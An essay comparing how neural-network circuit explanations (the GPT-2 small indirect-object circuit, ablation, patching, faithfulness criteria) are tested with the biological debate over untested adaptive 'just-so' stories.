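# Plausible stories and tested mechanisms in explanations of neural network circuits

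## What a circuit explanation claims

A circuit explanation is an account of how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. It identifies a small set of the network's parts, called the circuit, and specifies what each part does and how the parts combine. The field that produces these explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. It exists because nobody writes a neural network's inner workings by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and researchers then have to work out what those numbers compute together.

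Researchers write circuit explanations for people, so an explanation that nobody can follow doesn't count as a success. That requirement may lead researchers to accept attractive explanations that the evidence does not support. Biologists have argued for decades about a similar danger in stories about what an organ or a behaviour is for. The comparison helps only if it's clear what a researcher means by saying, for instance, that a certain part of a language model "moves the name", and understanding that takes some background on the parts and how researchers test them.

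### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token.

The network keeps a list of numbers for each token position, together called the residual stream. Each list starts as a description of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the list at the last position into logits. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can examine what any single part of the network contributed to it.

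Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. It then reads the stream at those positions, in proportion to the weights, and writes a transformed version into the stream at the current position. The query and key matrices set the weights, and the value and output matrices set what the head writes. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, as in "head 9.6".

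Attention layers alternate with layers of neurons, known as MLPs. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number. Many neurons stand for more than one thing. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more things than it has neurons by spreading each one over an overlapping combination of neurons. Under this hypothesis, a learned feature is a pattern across many neurons (a direction in the space of their activity). It may not match a concept people already have, and Bereska and Gavves's definition of a feature doesn't require it to.

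Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both an internal pattern and the property of the input that the pattern stands for, such as positive sentiment. This double use causes trouble because finding a pattern doesn't settle what it stands for.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a neural network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and neurons, and the edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers choose what to treat as nodes, and Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network, because different divisions serve different purposes.

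### Removing and replacing components

Observing a component shows what it does while everything else is running. To find out whether it matters, researchers interfere with it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gives noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the reference set, so the choice of reference inputs determines what the ablation removes.

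Activation patching swaps an output instead of deleting it. The researcher picks a "clean" prompt on which the network shows the behaviour and a "corrupted" prompt on which it doesn't, runs both, and then reruns the corrupted prompt with the output of one component, $k$, copied in from the clean run. If $F$ is a score for the behaviour, the patching effect is the score after the patch minus the score before it:

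$$\Delta(k) = F(\text{corrupted run with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{corrupted run})$$

If the corrupted run scores 0.1 and the patch raises the score to 2.1, the effect is 2.0. Researchers also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, where patching an important component lowers the score. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give this form of the measure in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* and warn that it is sensitive to the choice of $F$ and of corrupted prompt. A different $F$ can change how components rank in importance, and some corrupted prompts push the network into states it doesn't normally enter.

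Wang and colleagues introduced a narrower variant, path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. This let them separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The prompts came from 15 templates filled in with random names, places and items. The score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the giver's. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 for the recipient over the giver, and the model ranked the recipient higher 99.3% of the time.

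A simple procedure suffices for the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups, implements this procedure. They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Using path patching, they identified three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which they called Name Mover Heads, with a large direct effect in favour of the correct name. These heads attend mostly to the recipient, with an average weight of 0.59, and the more one of them attends to a name, the more it writes in favour of that name (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an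 average head.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), make the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John by altering their queries. The S-Inhibition Heads depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John", while Induction Heads attend to the token just after the first "John", using information that Previous Token Heads copy from each token to the next position.

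The signal that the earlier heads pass on is mostly a pointer to a place in the sentence. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where the position information was different, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, the drop was under 8% of that size. A reader who had only the three-step version would have had this detail wrong, because the natural inference from step 2 is that the heads pass on the name itself ("John is a duplicate, avoid John").

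The remaining groups fit the procedure less well. Two Negative Name Mover Heads attend to names and lower their logits. The researchers found the eight Backup Name Mover Heads only when they ablated all three Name Movers at once. They expected this to break the behaviour, but the logit difference dropped by just 5% because the backup heads took over.

The explanation also covers only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together made the network unable to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on the MLPs, but the explanation doesn't describe what they contribute.

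GPT-2 small was already far behind the leading models in 2022, but the case still matters because few others have been studied as closely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to try out a new way of measuring the effects of interventions, because researchers already know roughly what each group of heads does.

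### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that researchers still use to judge circuits. Here, $M$ is the whole network, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside $C$.

A circuit $C$ is *faithful* to a network $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, meaning that the circuit alone performs about as well as the network. The gap was 0.46 and the network's score was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

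A faithfulness test can miss redundant components. If a network does the same job by two parallel routes, a circuit containing only one of them will pass. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the network to behave alike when the same components are removed from both: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the researchers tested only some. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small values. A greedy search, which built up the worst subset it could one component at a time, found values as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is a poor guide to the network when those subsets are removed.

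*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the score substantially, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every component changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, particularly because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each component.

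The researchers also scored a naïve circuit that left out the ten Backup and Negative heads, which they had good reason to include. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would have been preferred on faithfulness alone. Removing heads at random or group by group showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the two did about equally badly under the greedy search.

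A circuit can also be unfaithful to the network because it does the task better than the network does. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same criteria to a circuit for learning from examples in the prompt. Its final set of 189 heads, run alone, outperforms the intact model, with a margin of 0.89 against 0.55 on one type of label. The late heads outside an earlier version of the circuit reduce performance on balance.

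### Five readings of "this head moves the name"

Someone who writes that head 9.9 moves the name might be making any of the following claims. Each needs more evidence than the one before, although the last is about history and doesn't strictly include the previous one.

1. **The information is present.** One can read the recipient's name off the head's output. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, is enough to show this.
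2. **The head affects the behaviour.** Ablating or patching it changes the logit difference on the tested prompts.
3. **The head performs a particular operation.** It copies the name it attends to. Here an ablation won't do, since a head can matter for many reasons; the relevant evidence is the link between attention and output, and the test of what the head would write for a given name.
4. **The head and its partners are the whole mechanism.** Nothing else in the network does a substantial part of the work. Completeness is the criterion aimed at this, and it is the one the indirect-object circuit failed under the hardest search.
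5. **Training produced the head for this effect.** The head is there, in this form, because moving names lowered the network's prediction error. Evidence for this has to come from how the network developed.

It is easy to mistake one reading for the next. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, summarises the early steps as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used", and gives an example of the difference. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models this cue raised the rate of picking that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether the models used the cue again when explaining their answers. In one model, a direction in the internal activity predicted the cue very well ($R^2$ of 0.95), and intervening on it shifted the explanation's next-token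 predictions. These results do not establish that the model used the cue, because a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of the same shift. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using a standard hierarchy from the theory of causation, which rises from correlations to effects of interventions to claims about what would have happened in a particular case. A successful patch shows that intervening at that point changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that it has found *the* mechanism, because other routes might produce the same behaviour. When they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The annotators assigned strengths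 to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely by convention, so the figure measures how far the wording can be overread, not how many findings are wrong.

### Two senses of function

The claim about training differs in kind from the others, and philosophers of biology have a well-developed way of explaining how. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Almost everyone would say that only pumping is its function, but philosophers give two quite different accounts of why.

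On the first account, known as causal-role function, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a function is always relative to an analysis. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, because that explanation appeals to the heart's capacity to pump. The heartbeat's sound plays no part in that explanation. If an analysis of a different capacity relied on the sound, the heart would function as a noise-maker relative to that analysis. Causal-role function involves no purposes, and Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, noted that it had found little support among philosophers of biology.

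Cummins knew that such analyses were easy to construct, so he held that an analysis is worth more to the degree that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole, differ from it in type, and are organised in a complex way. The indirect-object circuit does rather well by this standard. Copying a token and detecting a repeat are simpler than working out who received the drink, and most of the explanation lies in how the heads are connected.

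The second account, selected function, defines a part's function by its history. Larry Wright, one of the philosophers Cummins was arguing against, held that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines a trait's function in evolutionary terms, as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Ancestral hearts made sounds too, but they helped their owners survive by pumping. Selected function allows for malfunction, which the causal-role account struggles with. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, as Millikan (1989) observes in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Selected function also excludes clouds, which have the causal role of producing rain in the water cycle but aren't *for* anything.

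Millikan accepts that if random molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because it has no history. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to output the exact weights of GPT-2 small, every ablation, patch and copying test would give the same result as on the real model, but none of its heads would have a function selected by training. Tests on the finished network can therefore establish causal roles but not selected functions. Millikan would reply that in the actual world, complicated and useful present-day properties are a reliable sign of the right history. Perhaps so, but evidence that a system has some selected functions doesn't show which of a part's effects was selected, such as whether a heart was selected for pumping or for the sound it makes.

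The same ambiguity arises for the Name Movers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that part of the circuit carries out a more general procedure for copying from a list of options. If training favoured these heads for a particular function, it may have been this general copying, with identifying indirect objects as one use among many.

### Comprehensible and plausible

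An explanation is comprehensible if a person can follow it, and plausible if it seems likely to someone who hasn't yet tested it. A comprehensible explanation can be implausible, though the two properties are easy to confuse because a story that is easy to follow tends to feel right. For example, "GPT-2 small picks whichever name comes first in the alphabet" is easy to understand, but hardly anyone would believe it. An explanation can also be accurate without being comprehensible, as a complete table of the network's weights would be.

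Comprehensibility influences circuit research before any evidence is collected. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", and they described circuit analysis as a search for a subgraph that is both human-understandable and responsible for the task. That is a reasonable goal, but it becomes a problem when plausibility substitutes for a test. Wang and colleagues offer two untested explanations, which they label as conjecture. They suggest that the Negative Name Movers might help the network hedge and so avoid large errors, and that the Backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Both explanations are easy to believe, but they are about why training produced these heads, and the experiments on the finished network don't test that. By contrast, the subsets on which the circuit failed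 the completeness test had no obvious interpretation and mostly mixed heads from several of the named groups.

Comprehensible explanations are also useful because a person who can follow one can work out what it predicts. If GPT-2 small finds the recipient by picking out the name that isn't repeated, repeating the recipient's name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The network then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The explanation passed a test it could have failed, but the researchers add that someone might have found the same weakness without knowing the circuit, and that on these prompts the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second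 "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover.

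## The case against untested adaptive stories, and the replies

Evolutionary biologists often ask what a trait is for, and natural selection makes the question legitimate. If animals differ in heritable ways, and some leave more offspring because of the difference, the useful variants spread. A trait that exists because selection favoured it for a particular effect is an adaptation. The eye is an adaptation for seeing, but few traits have such an obvious function. A biologist who assumes that every trait is an adaptation can nearly always think of something it might be for.

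Critics call such accounts just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales. In one of them, the elephant has a trunk because a crocodile pulled its nose. In biology, a just-so story is an account of what something is for that people accept because it is plausible, without a test that could have proved it wrong. The account may still be true, but critics object to believing it on plausibility alone.

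The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin turned this complaint into a general attack on what they called the adaptationist programme in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces the disagreement over selection's importance to the nineteenth century. By the early 1930s, Ronald Fisher was treating selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve, while Sewall Wright argued for several. The 1979 paper was unusual because it examined how biologists reasoned and how that reasoning could protect a bad explanation.

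### How a story comes to be accepted

On Gould and Lewontin's account, a biologist divides the organism into traits and then proposes a purpose for each one separately. The division itself can be wrong, and the human chin, which other apes lack, may be an example. The lower jaw grows as two fields, the part that holds the teeth and the bone beneath it, and a chin is what sticks out when the upper part recedes further than the lower. If so, selection didn't shape the chin itself, and the question of what it is for has no answer. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism*, a 2023 paper, still cites the chin as a common example of a by-product, left behind as human teeth and jaw muscles shrank.

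In the most careful reply to the paper, *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1983) held that selection explains the chin indirectly, because the chin is a compromise between two growth fields that are each under selection. That may well be right, but it gives the chin a cause without a function, which is close to Gould and Lewontin's point. Researchers who study neural networks face the same difficulty. An attention head is a separate unit because engineers designed the network that way, and training did not necessarily give each head its own function.

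If a trait looks badly designed for its supposed purpose, a biologist can say that an organism cannot perfect every part at once and that this part is the best available compromise. Gould and Lewontin objected that this makes even imperfection a result of adaptation.

When the evidence went against a proposed purpose, Gould and Lewontin argued, biologists usually proposed another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they worked as a sieve to keep out large particles. They first explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as equipment for contests between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer accounts might all be correct, but worried that when one purpose failed, no one asked whether the part had a purpose at all. Sometimes biologists assumed there was an adaptive explanation without specifying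 one. Costa and Bisol (1978) looked for a link between genetic variation in deep-sea animals and the stability of the environment, found none, and concluded that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.

Another mistake is to infer a trait's origin from its present use. *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny forelimbs, which, according to a museum label in Boston, may have helped the animal get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin offered a sillier possibility, that males used them to titillate females. Either might be true, but neither would explain why the forelimbs became so small, since the ancestors of *Tyrannosaurus* had longer ones that would have worked at least as well. The reduction may simply have accompanied the growth of the head and hind legs. This argument depends on the distinction between causal-role function and selected function, since the forelimbs could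 have helped the animal get up without being small for that reason.

These habits would do limited harm if biologists tested the stories they settled on. Gould and Lewontin's most serious charge was that many biologists didn't, and instead treated a story's consistency with natural selection as sufficient, a "reliance upon plausibility alone". This makes the general assumption very hard to refute, because each story needs only to be plausible and biologists can keep replacing one story with another.

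### The spandrels

The paper takes its title from St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a round dome rests on four arches arranged in a square. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering, roughly triangular surface below the rim of the dome. Gould and Lewontin called these surfaces spandrels. Each has a mosaic of one of the four evangelists, with a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow space at the bottom. The arches and the dome came first, and the artists made good use of the surfaces that resulted. The pictures fit so well that a visitor could imagine the builders arranged the arches to make room for them.

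Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, the source of the other half of the title, reasons as the visitor does. He claims that noses exist to carry spectacles, and offers as evidence that we have spectacles.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected that the spandrels were a design choice. Architects call these surfaces pendentives, and Dennett argued that the builders could have supported the dome in other ways, such as with brackets or squinches (small arches or ledges built across the corners). He argued that they chose pendentives because these make good surfaces for mosaics, which would make the standard example of a by-product an adaptation.

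Gould, in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997), replied that he and Lewontin had been referring to the number and shape of the surfaces. Four arches in a square leave four roughly triangular surfaces, whatever purpose those surfaces serve. The engineering also counts against Dennett. Philip Steadman, in *the spandrels of san marco or rather the pendentives*, points out that brackets and squinches would have worked only for much smaller domes. But Steadman's account is awkward for Gould and Lewontin too, because the pendentives carry the weight of the dome down to the columns, an important purpose unrelated to the evangelists.

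"Why are the spandrels there?" combines several questions. The geometry determines their number, their bulk is needed to hold up the dome, and they were later used for mosaics. A visitor who guessed from the mosaics that the spandrels were built for decoration would have been wrong, even though the spandrels do have a purpose. Learning that they are useful would not have corrected the mistake.

### The bluebird experiment

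Gould and Lewontin's best example of a story accepted too early is an experiment on mountain bluebirds that David Barash published in 1976. Barash wanted to know whether males guard against cuckoldry, or raising another male's young. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away foraging. When the resident returned, Barash counted his aggressive approaches to the stuffed male and to his mate. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards.

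On the first occasion, the males were very aggressive towards the model and also substantially aggressive towards their mates. Over the next two, their aggression towards the model declined steadily, and their aggression towards their mates fell almost to zero.

Barash argued that evolutionary theory predicts this. Before the eggs are laid, a rival could still father the young, so a male gains by driving the rival off. He might even gain by driving off a mate who seems to have been unfaithful, if he can find another. Once the eggs are in the nest, a rival can no longer father them, so aggression has little benefit.

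A duller explanation is that the male recognised the stuffed bird as harmless when he came home to it the second and third times, and ignored it. Both accounts predict a decline, and Barash's design couldn't separate them because the stage of nesting and the number of times a male had met the model always changed together.

Gould and Lewontin proposed an easy way to tell the two explanations apart: show the model to some males for the first time after the eggs are laid. If Barash was right, those males should be fairly calm. If the males in his experiment had merely learned to recognise the model, the new males should attack it as fiercely as his did on the first day. Wang and colleagues' control sentence, which repeated the giver's name, served a similar purpose.

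Morton and colleagues (1978) then repeated the experiment on eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, with some changes, including a stuffed female. They hoped to confirm Barash's result but couldn't. After inspecting the model, the males were not aggressive towards their mates at any stage of nesting. The females were more violent than the males, and one flew off with the stuffed female's head.

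This might have cast doubt on the cuckoldry account, but Morton and colleagues suggested that spare females are common among mountain bluebirds and scarce among eastern ones. A male mountain bluebird can drive off a suspect mate because he can replace her, while an eastern male does better to keep his. They concluded that both sets of results agreed with evolutionary theory, as they presumed the results of any careful study would. Gould and Lewontin questioned the use of a theory that no careful study can count against.

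Gould and Lewontin's criticism is fair but limited. They showed that Barash's evidence gave no reason to prefer his explanation, and that the suggestion about spare females was used to explain away a failure before anyone had checked it. They did not show that Barash's males had recognised the model. The two species could also really differ, and a researcher could test the suggestion about spare females by removing some females and seeing how quickly the males find new mates.

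### Five alternatives to direct adaptation

An adaptive story is easier to accept when nobody has listed the alternatives. Gould and Lewontin therefore listed five kinds of explanation a biologist might consider besides the direct one, that selection favoured the trait for a particular use.

1. **Chance, with neither selection nor adaptation.** Luck in which animals happen to breed can spread a gene variant through a whole population, a process called genetic drift. In a steady population of 50 animals with two copies of each gene, a new mutation that has no effect on survival or breeding has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing every other version.
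2. **Selection on some other part.** The forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have shrunk because of how they grow in relation to the head and hind legs, with selection acting only on the latter.
3. **Selection and adaptation coming apart.** Imagine a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. It will spread, but if food for the young is limited the extra offspring will die and the population will be no better suited to its surroundings. The reverse also happens. Some corals grow into a shape that suits the local currents, and the differences between them need not be genetic.
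4. **Several solutions that are equally good.** *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail, tends to have a white, thick, squat shell on windy coasts, for ordinary adaptive reasons. Its populations reach whiteness by two developmental routes, thickness by two and squatness by three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains the squat white shell, but there may be no adaptive reason why one island has one combination and the next island another.
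5. **A later use for something that was already there.** Blushing might turn out to have a role in human courtship. That wouldn't explain why blood is red.

Mayr answered that all of these alternatives ultimately rest on natural selection, and that a properly conducted adaptationist programme already includes them. His answer works for the snails and is reasonable for the forelimbs, but it doesn't work for drift, which Gould and Lewontin put first because it involves no selection on the trait. Even where Mayr is right about the ultimate cause, the alternatives lead to different answers about what a particular part is for.

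### Three kinds of adaptationism

Much of the argument went on at cross purposes because "adaptationism" covered several views. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separated them:

- *Empirical* adaptationism is a claim about nature. Selection is powerful and present almost everywhere, few constraints limit the variation it works on, and one can largely predict and explain how organisms evolve by attending to selection alone.
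- *Explanatory* adaptationism is a claim about which questions matter. The great problem of biology is why organisms appear designed and suit their surroundings so well, and selection is the solution to it.
- *Methodological* adaptationism is advice. The best way to study an organism is to look for adaptation and good design.

None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that Richard Dawkins, a leading defender of Darwinian explanation, accepts the explanatory view without the empirical one. He cites Dawkins's attitude to the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift. This would count against empirical adaptationism about molecules, but it doesn't trouble Dawkins, since nobody proposes drift as the explanation of the eye. Godfrey-Smith adds that Dawkins and Dennett sometimes slip into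 a bolder view, that good design is everywhere, even where nobody has noticed it yet, and that they must then answer the critics about drift and constraints.

The 1979 paper's examples of drift and correlated growth are evidence against empirical adaptationism. They also weaken methodological adaptationism in one respect, as Godfrey-Smith notes. If selection shaped nearly everything, looking for adaptation first would mean checking the most likely answer first, but the paper disputes that premise. It does little to weaken explanatory adaptationism, because selection could be rare and still be the only thing that explains eyes.

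The bluebird case counts against a standard of evidence under which a hypothesis becomes a finding as soon as it fits the observations. No version of adaptationism requires that standard, so the case doesn't refute any of the three. A biologist could hold all of them and still insist on showing the model to fresh males.

In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick agrees that the empirical, methodological and explanatory views are logically independent, but argues that biologists' defenses of the first two depend on the explanatory one. For example, selection may be enough to explain why a trait beat the other available variants, but not why other variants never appeared. Someone who therefore calls selection a sufficient explanation of the trait has already decided that only the first question matters. If Novick is right, biologists prefer stories about purpose partly because of what they find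 interesting, which is not evidence about how a given trait arose.

### Mayr's defence of asking why

Mayr agreed with much of the criticism. He thought the attack on unsupported explanations "fully justified", although he added that the most absurd of them were generations old. He denied that selection can produce perfection because, among other reasons, chance affects which animals breed, and selection acts on whole individuals, so a slightly harmful trait can spread along with a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly counts him as an explanatory and methodological adaptationist who rejected the empirical view.

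Mayr defended the habit of asking what things are for. William Harvey's question about why veins have valves helped lead him to the circulation of the blood, and Mayr doubted that anyone would know what the thymus, the spleen or the pituitary gland does if physiologists hadn't assumed that each did something. Continuing to ask can also help when a trait looks harmful. Large albatrosses raise one chick every second year and don't start breeding until they are six to eight years old. This slow schedule seems a poor way to leave descendants, but it makes sense given that only the most experienced birds manage to raise young in the stormy southern oceans.

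Mayr saw nothing wrong with trying another adaptive hypothesis when one fails, since every science does the same. Researchers studying how birds find their way, for example, tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. The comparison is good up to a point, but those researchers already knew that birds find their way, so some explanation of that kind had to be correct. There may be no correct adaptive explanation of the chin, since nobody knows in advance that it has a function.

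He also argued that biologists should try selection first, because they can support an adaptive explanation by showing that selection would favour the trait, but can almost never prove that a trait arose by chance. In his view, they should turn to chance only after all attempts to explain the trait by selection have failed. This is the weakest part of his case. Showing that selection would favour a trait now doesn't show that it did so when the trait arose, as the forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* illustrate. And if biologists can always come up with another adaptive story, they will never have reason to consider chance. Some biologists recommend the opposite starting point. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) argues for a neutral null, meaning that one assumes evolution without selection until the evidence rules it out. Correlated growth is another alternative, and biologists can test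 for it directly by measuring how limb length changes with body size across related species.

Godfrey-Smith describes a better argument for looking for adaptation first. Constraints on evolution may be hard to detect directly, but a biologist can work out the best design and check whether the animal departs from it. A departure is a sign that something other than selection is involved, and may give a clue to what it is. This works only if the biologist is willing to let the adaptive hypothesis fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a committed empirical adaptationist responds to a mismatch by building a new model of selection, and then the mismatch can't reveal a constraint.

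### Adaptive hypotheses as a source of predictions

Dennett made his main defence of adaptationism in his 1983 paper *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology: The "Panglossian paradigm" defended*. Researchers who study animal behaviour can treat an animal as an agent with beliefs and goals, work out what it would sensibly do, and then check whether it does. Dennett thought this approach was closely related to assuming good design in evolution, and that both were productive for the same reason.

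Dennett's example was the vervet monkey, which gives different alarm calls for different predators. The leopard call might be a warning to other monkeys, or just a noise that a frightened monkey makes. If it is a warning, a monkey on its own has no reason to call. He reported that lone males travelling between groups take to the trees in silence. The evidence is anecdotal, as he admitted, and it doesn't show that the monkeys have beliefs about what others know. But it counts against the idea that fear alone produces the call, and nobody would have thought the silence worth recording without first asking what the call was for.

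Dawkins (1983) titled his commentary on Dennett's article *Adaptationism was always predictive and needed no defense*. As an example, he cites a comparison of primates by Harcourt and colleagues (1981). When a female mates with several males in quick succession, their sperm compete, so selection should favour males that produce more sperm. Males of such species should therefore have large testes for their body size. The measurements could easily have contradicted this prediction, but across the primates they fit it. Chimpanzees, for instance, have much larger testes than gorillas, although gorillas are far heavier.

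These examples show that some adaptive hypotheses can be tested, and they support the methodological view. They don't strengthen Barash's evidence, because the rival hypothesis made the same successful prediction as his. A lone monkey's silence is better evidence because the rival account, that the call is only a noise of fear, predicts that the monkey will call even when alone.

### The paper's rhetoric

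Some biologists thought that Gould and Lewontin had won readers over by style. Queller (1995) parodied their paper in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* to show how much more persuasive a clever metaphor can make an argument. He also accused them of describing, or perhaps inventing, a class of biologists who always make the same silly mistake. Mayr had similarly doubted that their description fitted the average evolutionist.

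Queller also argued that Pangloss better represents Gould and Lewontin's side than the adaptationists'. In Voltaire's novel, Pangloss explains his venereal disease as an unavoidable result of bringing chocolate to Europe, since both came from the New World. He treats the disease as a side effect of something useful rather than as useful in itself, which is much closer to Gould and Lewontin's second alternative than to an adaptive story.

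Still, Queller conceded that the charge was partly true. During the 1970s, biologists who studied social behaviour acquired powerful new ideas and rushed to propose adaptive hypotheses, sometimes with little regard for evidence. He compared this to a gold rush, in which prospectors stake their claims first and have the nuggets tested later, and he judged that much of the gold had since proved genuine. He regarded what Gould and Lewontin called storytelling as hypothesis generation. Either description can be accurate, depending on whether anyone later tests the hypotheses.

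Queller also reported a finding that a large fraction of the articles citing Gould and Lewontin's paper mention the non-adaptive alternatives, explain why they don't fit the case at hand and settle on an adaptive explanation. He took this as a sign that the alternatives had not been very fruitful. But an article that considers the alternatives and gives evidence against them has done what Gould and Lewontin asked for, so we can't draw Queller's conclusion from the count without checking how good the articles' reasons were.

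### Looking for a function and confirming one

Biologists have largely accepted the moderate part of the criticism. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (2012) describes constraints, spandrels and changes of function as standard textbook material, and biologists have developed quantitative and experimental tests that can distinguish adaptations from the alternatives. The advice to look for function first has also survived, because the critics' best arguments concern what biologists should do after they find a candidate function. Asking what head 9.9 is for is likewise a sensible way to choose the next experiment on a language model. The answer that comes to mind may be correct, but how easily it came to mind isn't evidence for it.

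Harvey both asked why veins have valves and tested how the valves work. He tied a band around a man's arm so that the veins stood out, then pressed along them with a finger. He could push the blood towards the heart, but the valves stopped it when he pushed the other way.

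## How biologists test what a trait is for

Harvey's experiment showed what the valves in a vein do, but not that natural selection favoured valves for doing it. That claim is harder to support because the selection happened long ago, in animals nobody can examine. Biologists have several ways of testing such claims, and each rules out only some of the alternative explanations.

### How much of a trait selection explains

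"Selection shaped this trait" can be a weak claim or a very strong one. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguished three versions:

- Selection played *some role* in the trait's evolution.
- Selection was an *important* cause of it.
- Selection is a *sufficient* explanation, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning that it does better than the realistic alternatives. (Elephants that escape predators by flying are not a realistic alternative.)

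Selection can play a role without being important. Suppose a version of a gene reduces its carriers' reproductive success by a small fraction $s$ in a population with $N$ breeding animals. If $2Ns$ is far below 1, chance differences in who breeds outweigh the effect of selection. With $s = 0.001$, a population of 50 gives $2Ns = 0.1$, and a biologist could ignore selection when predicting what happens to that version of the gene. In a population of 50,000, $2Ns = 100$, and ignoring selection would be a serious mistake.

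Selection can also be important without being sufficient, as the sickle-cell gene shows. People with one sickle-cell copy and one ordinary copy have an advantage where malaria is common, but they can't pass that combination to all their children. So however strong selection is, it never produces a population in which everyone has the combination.

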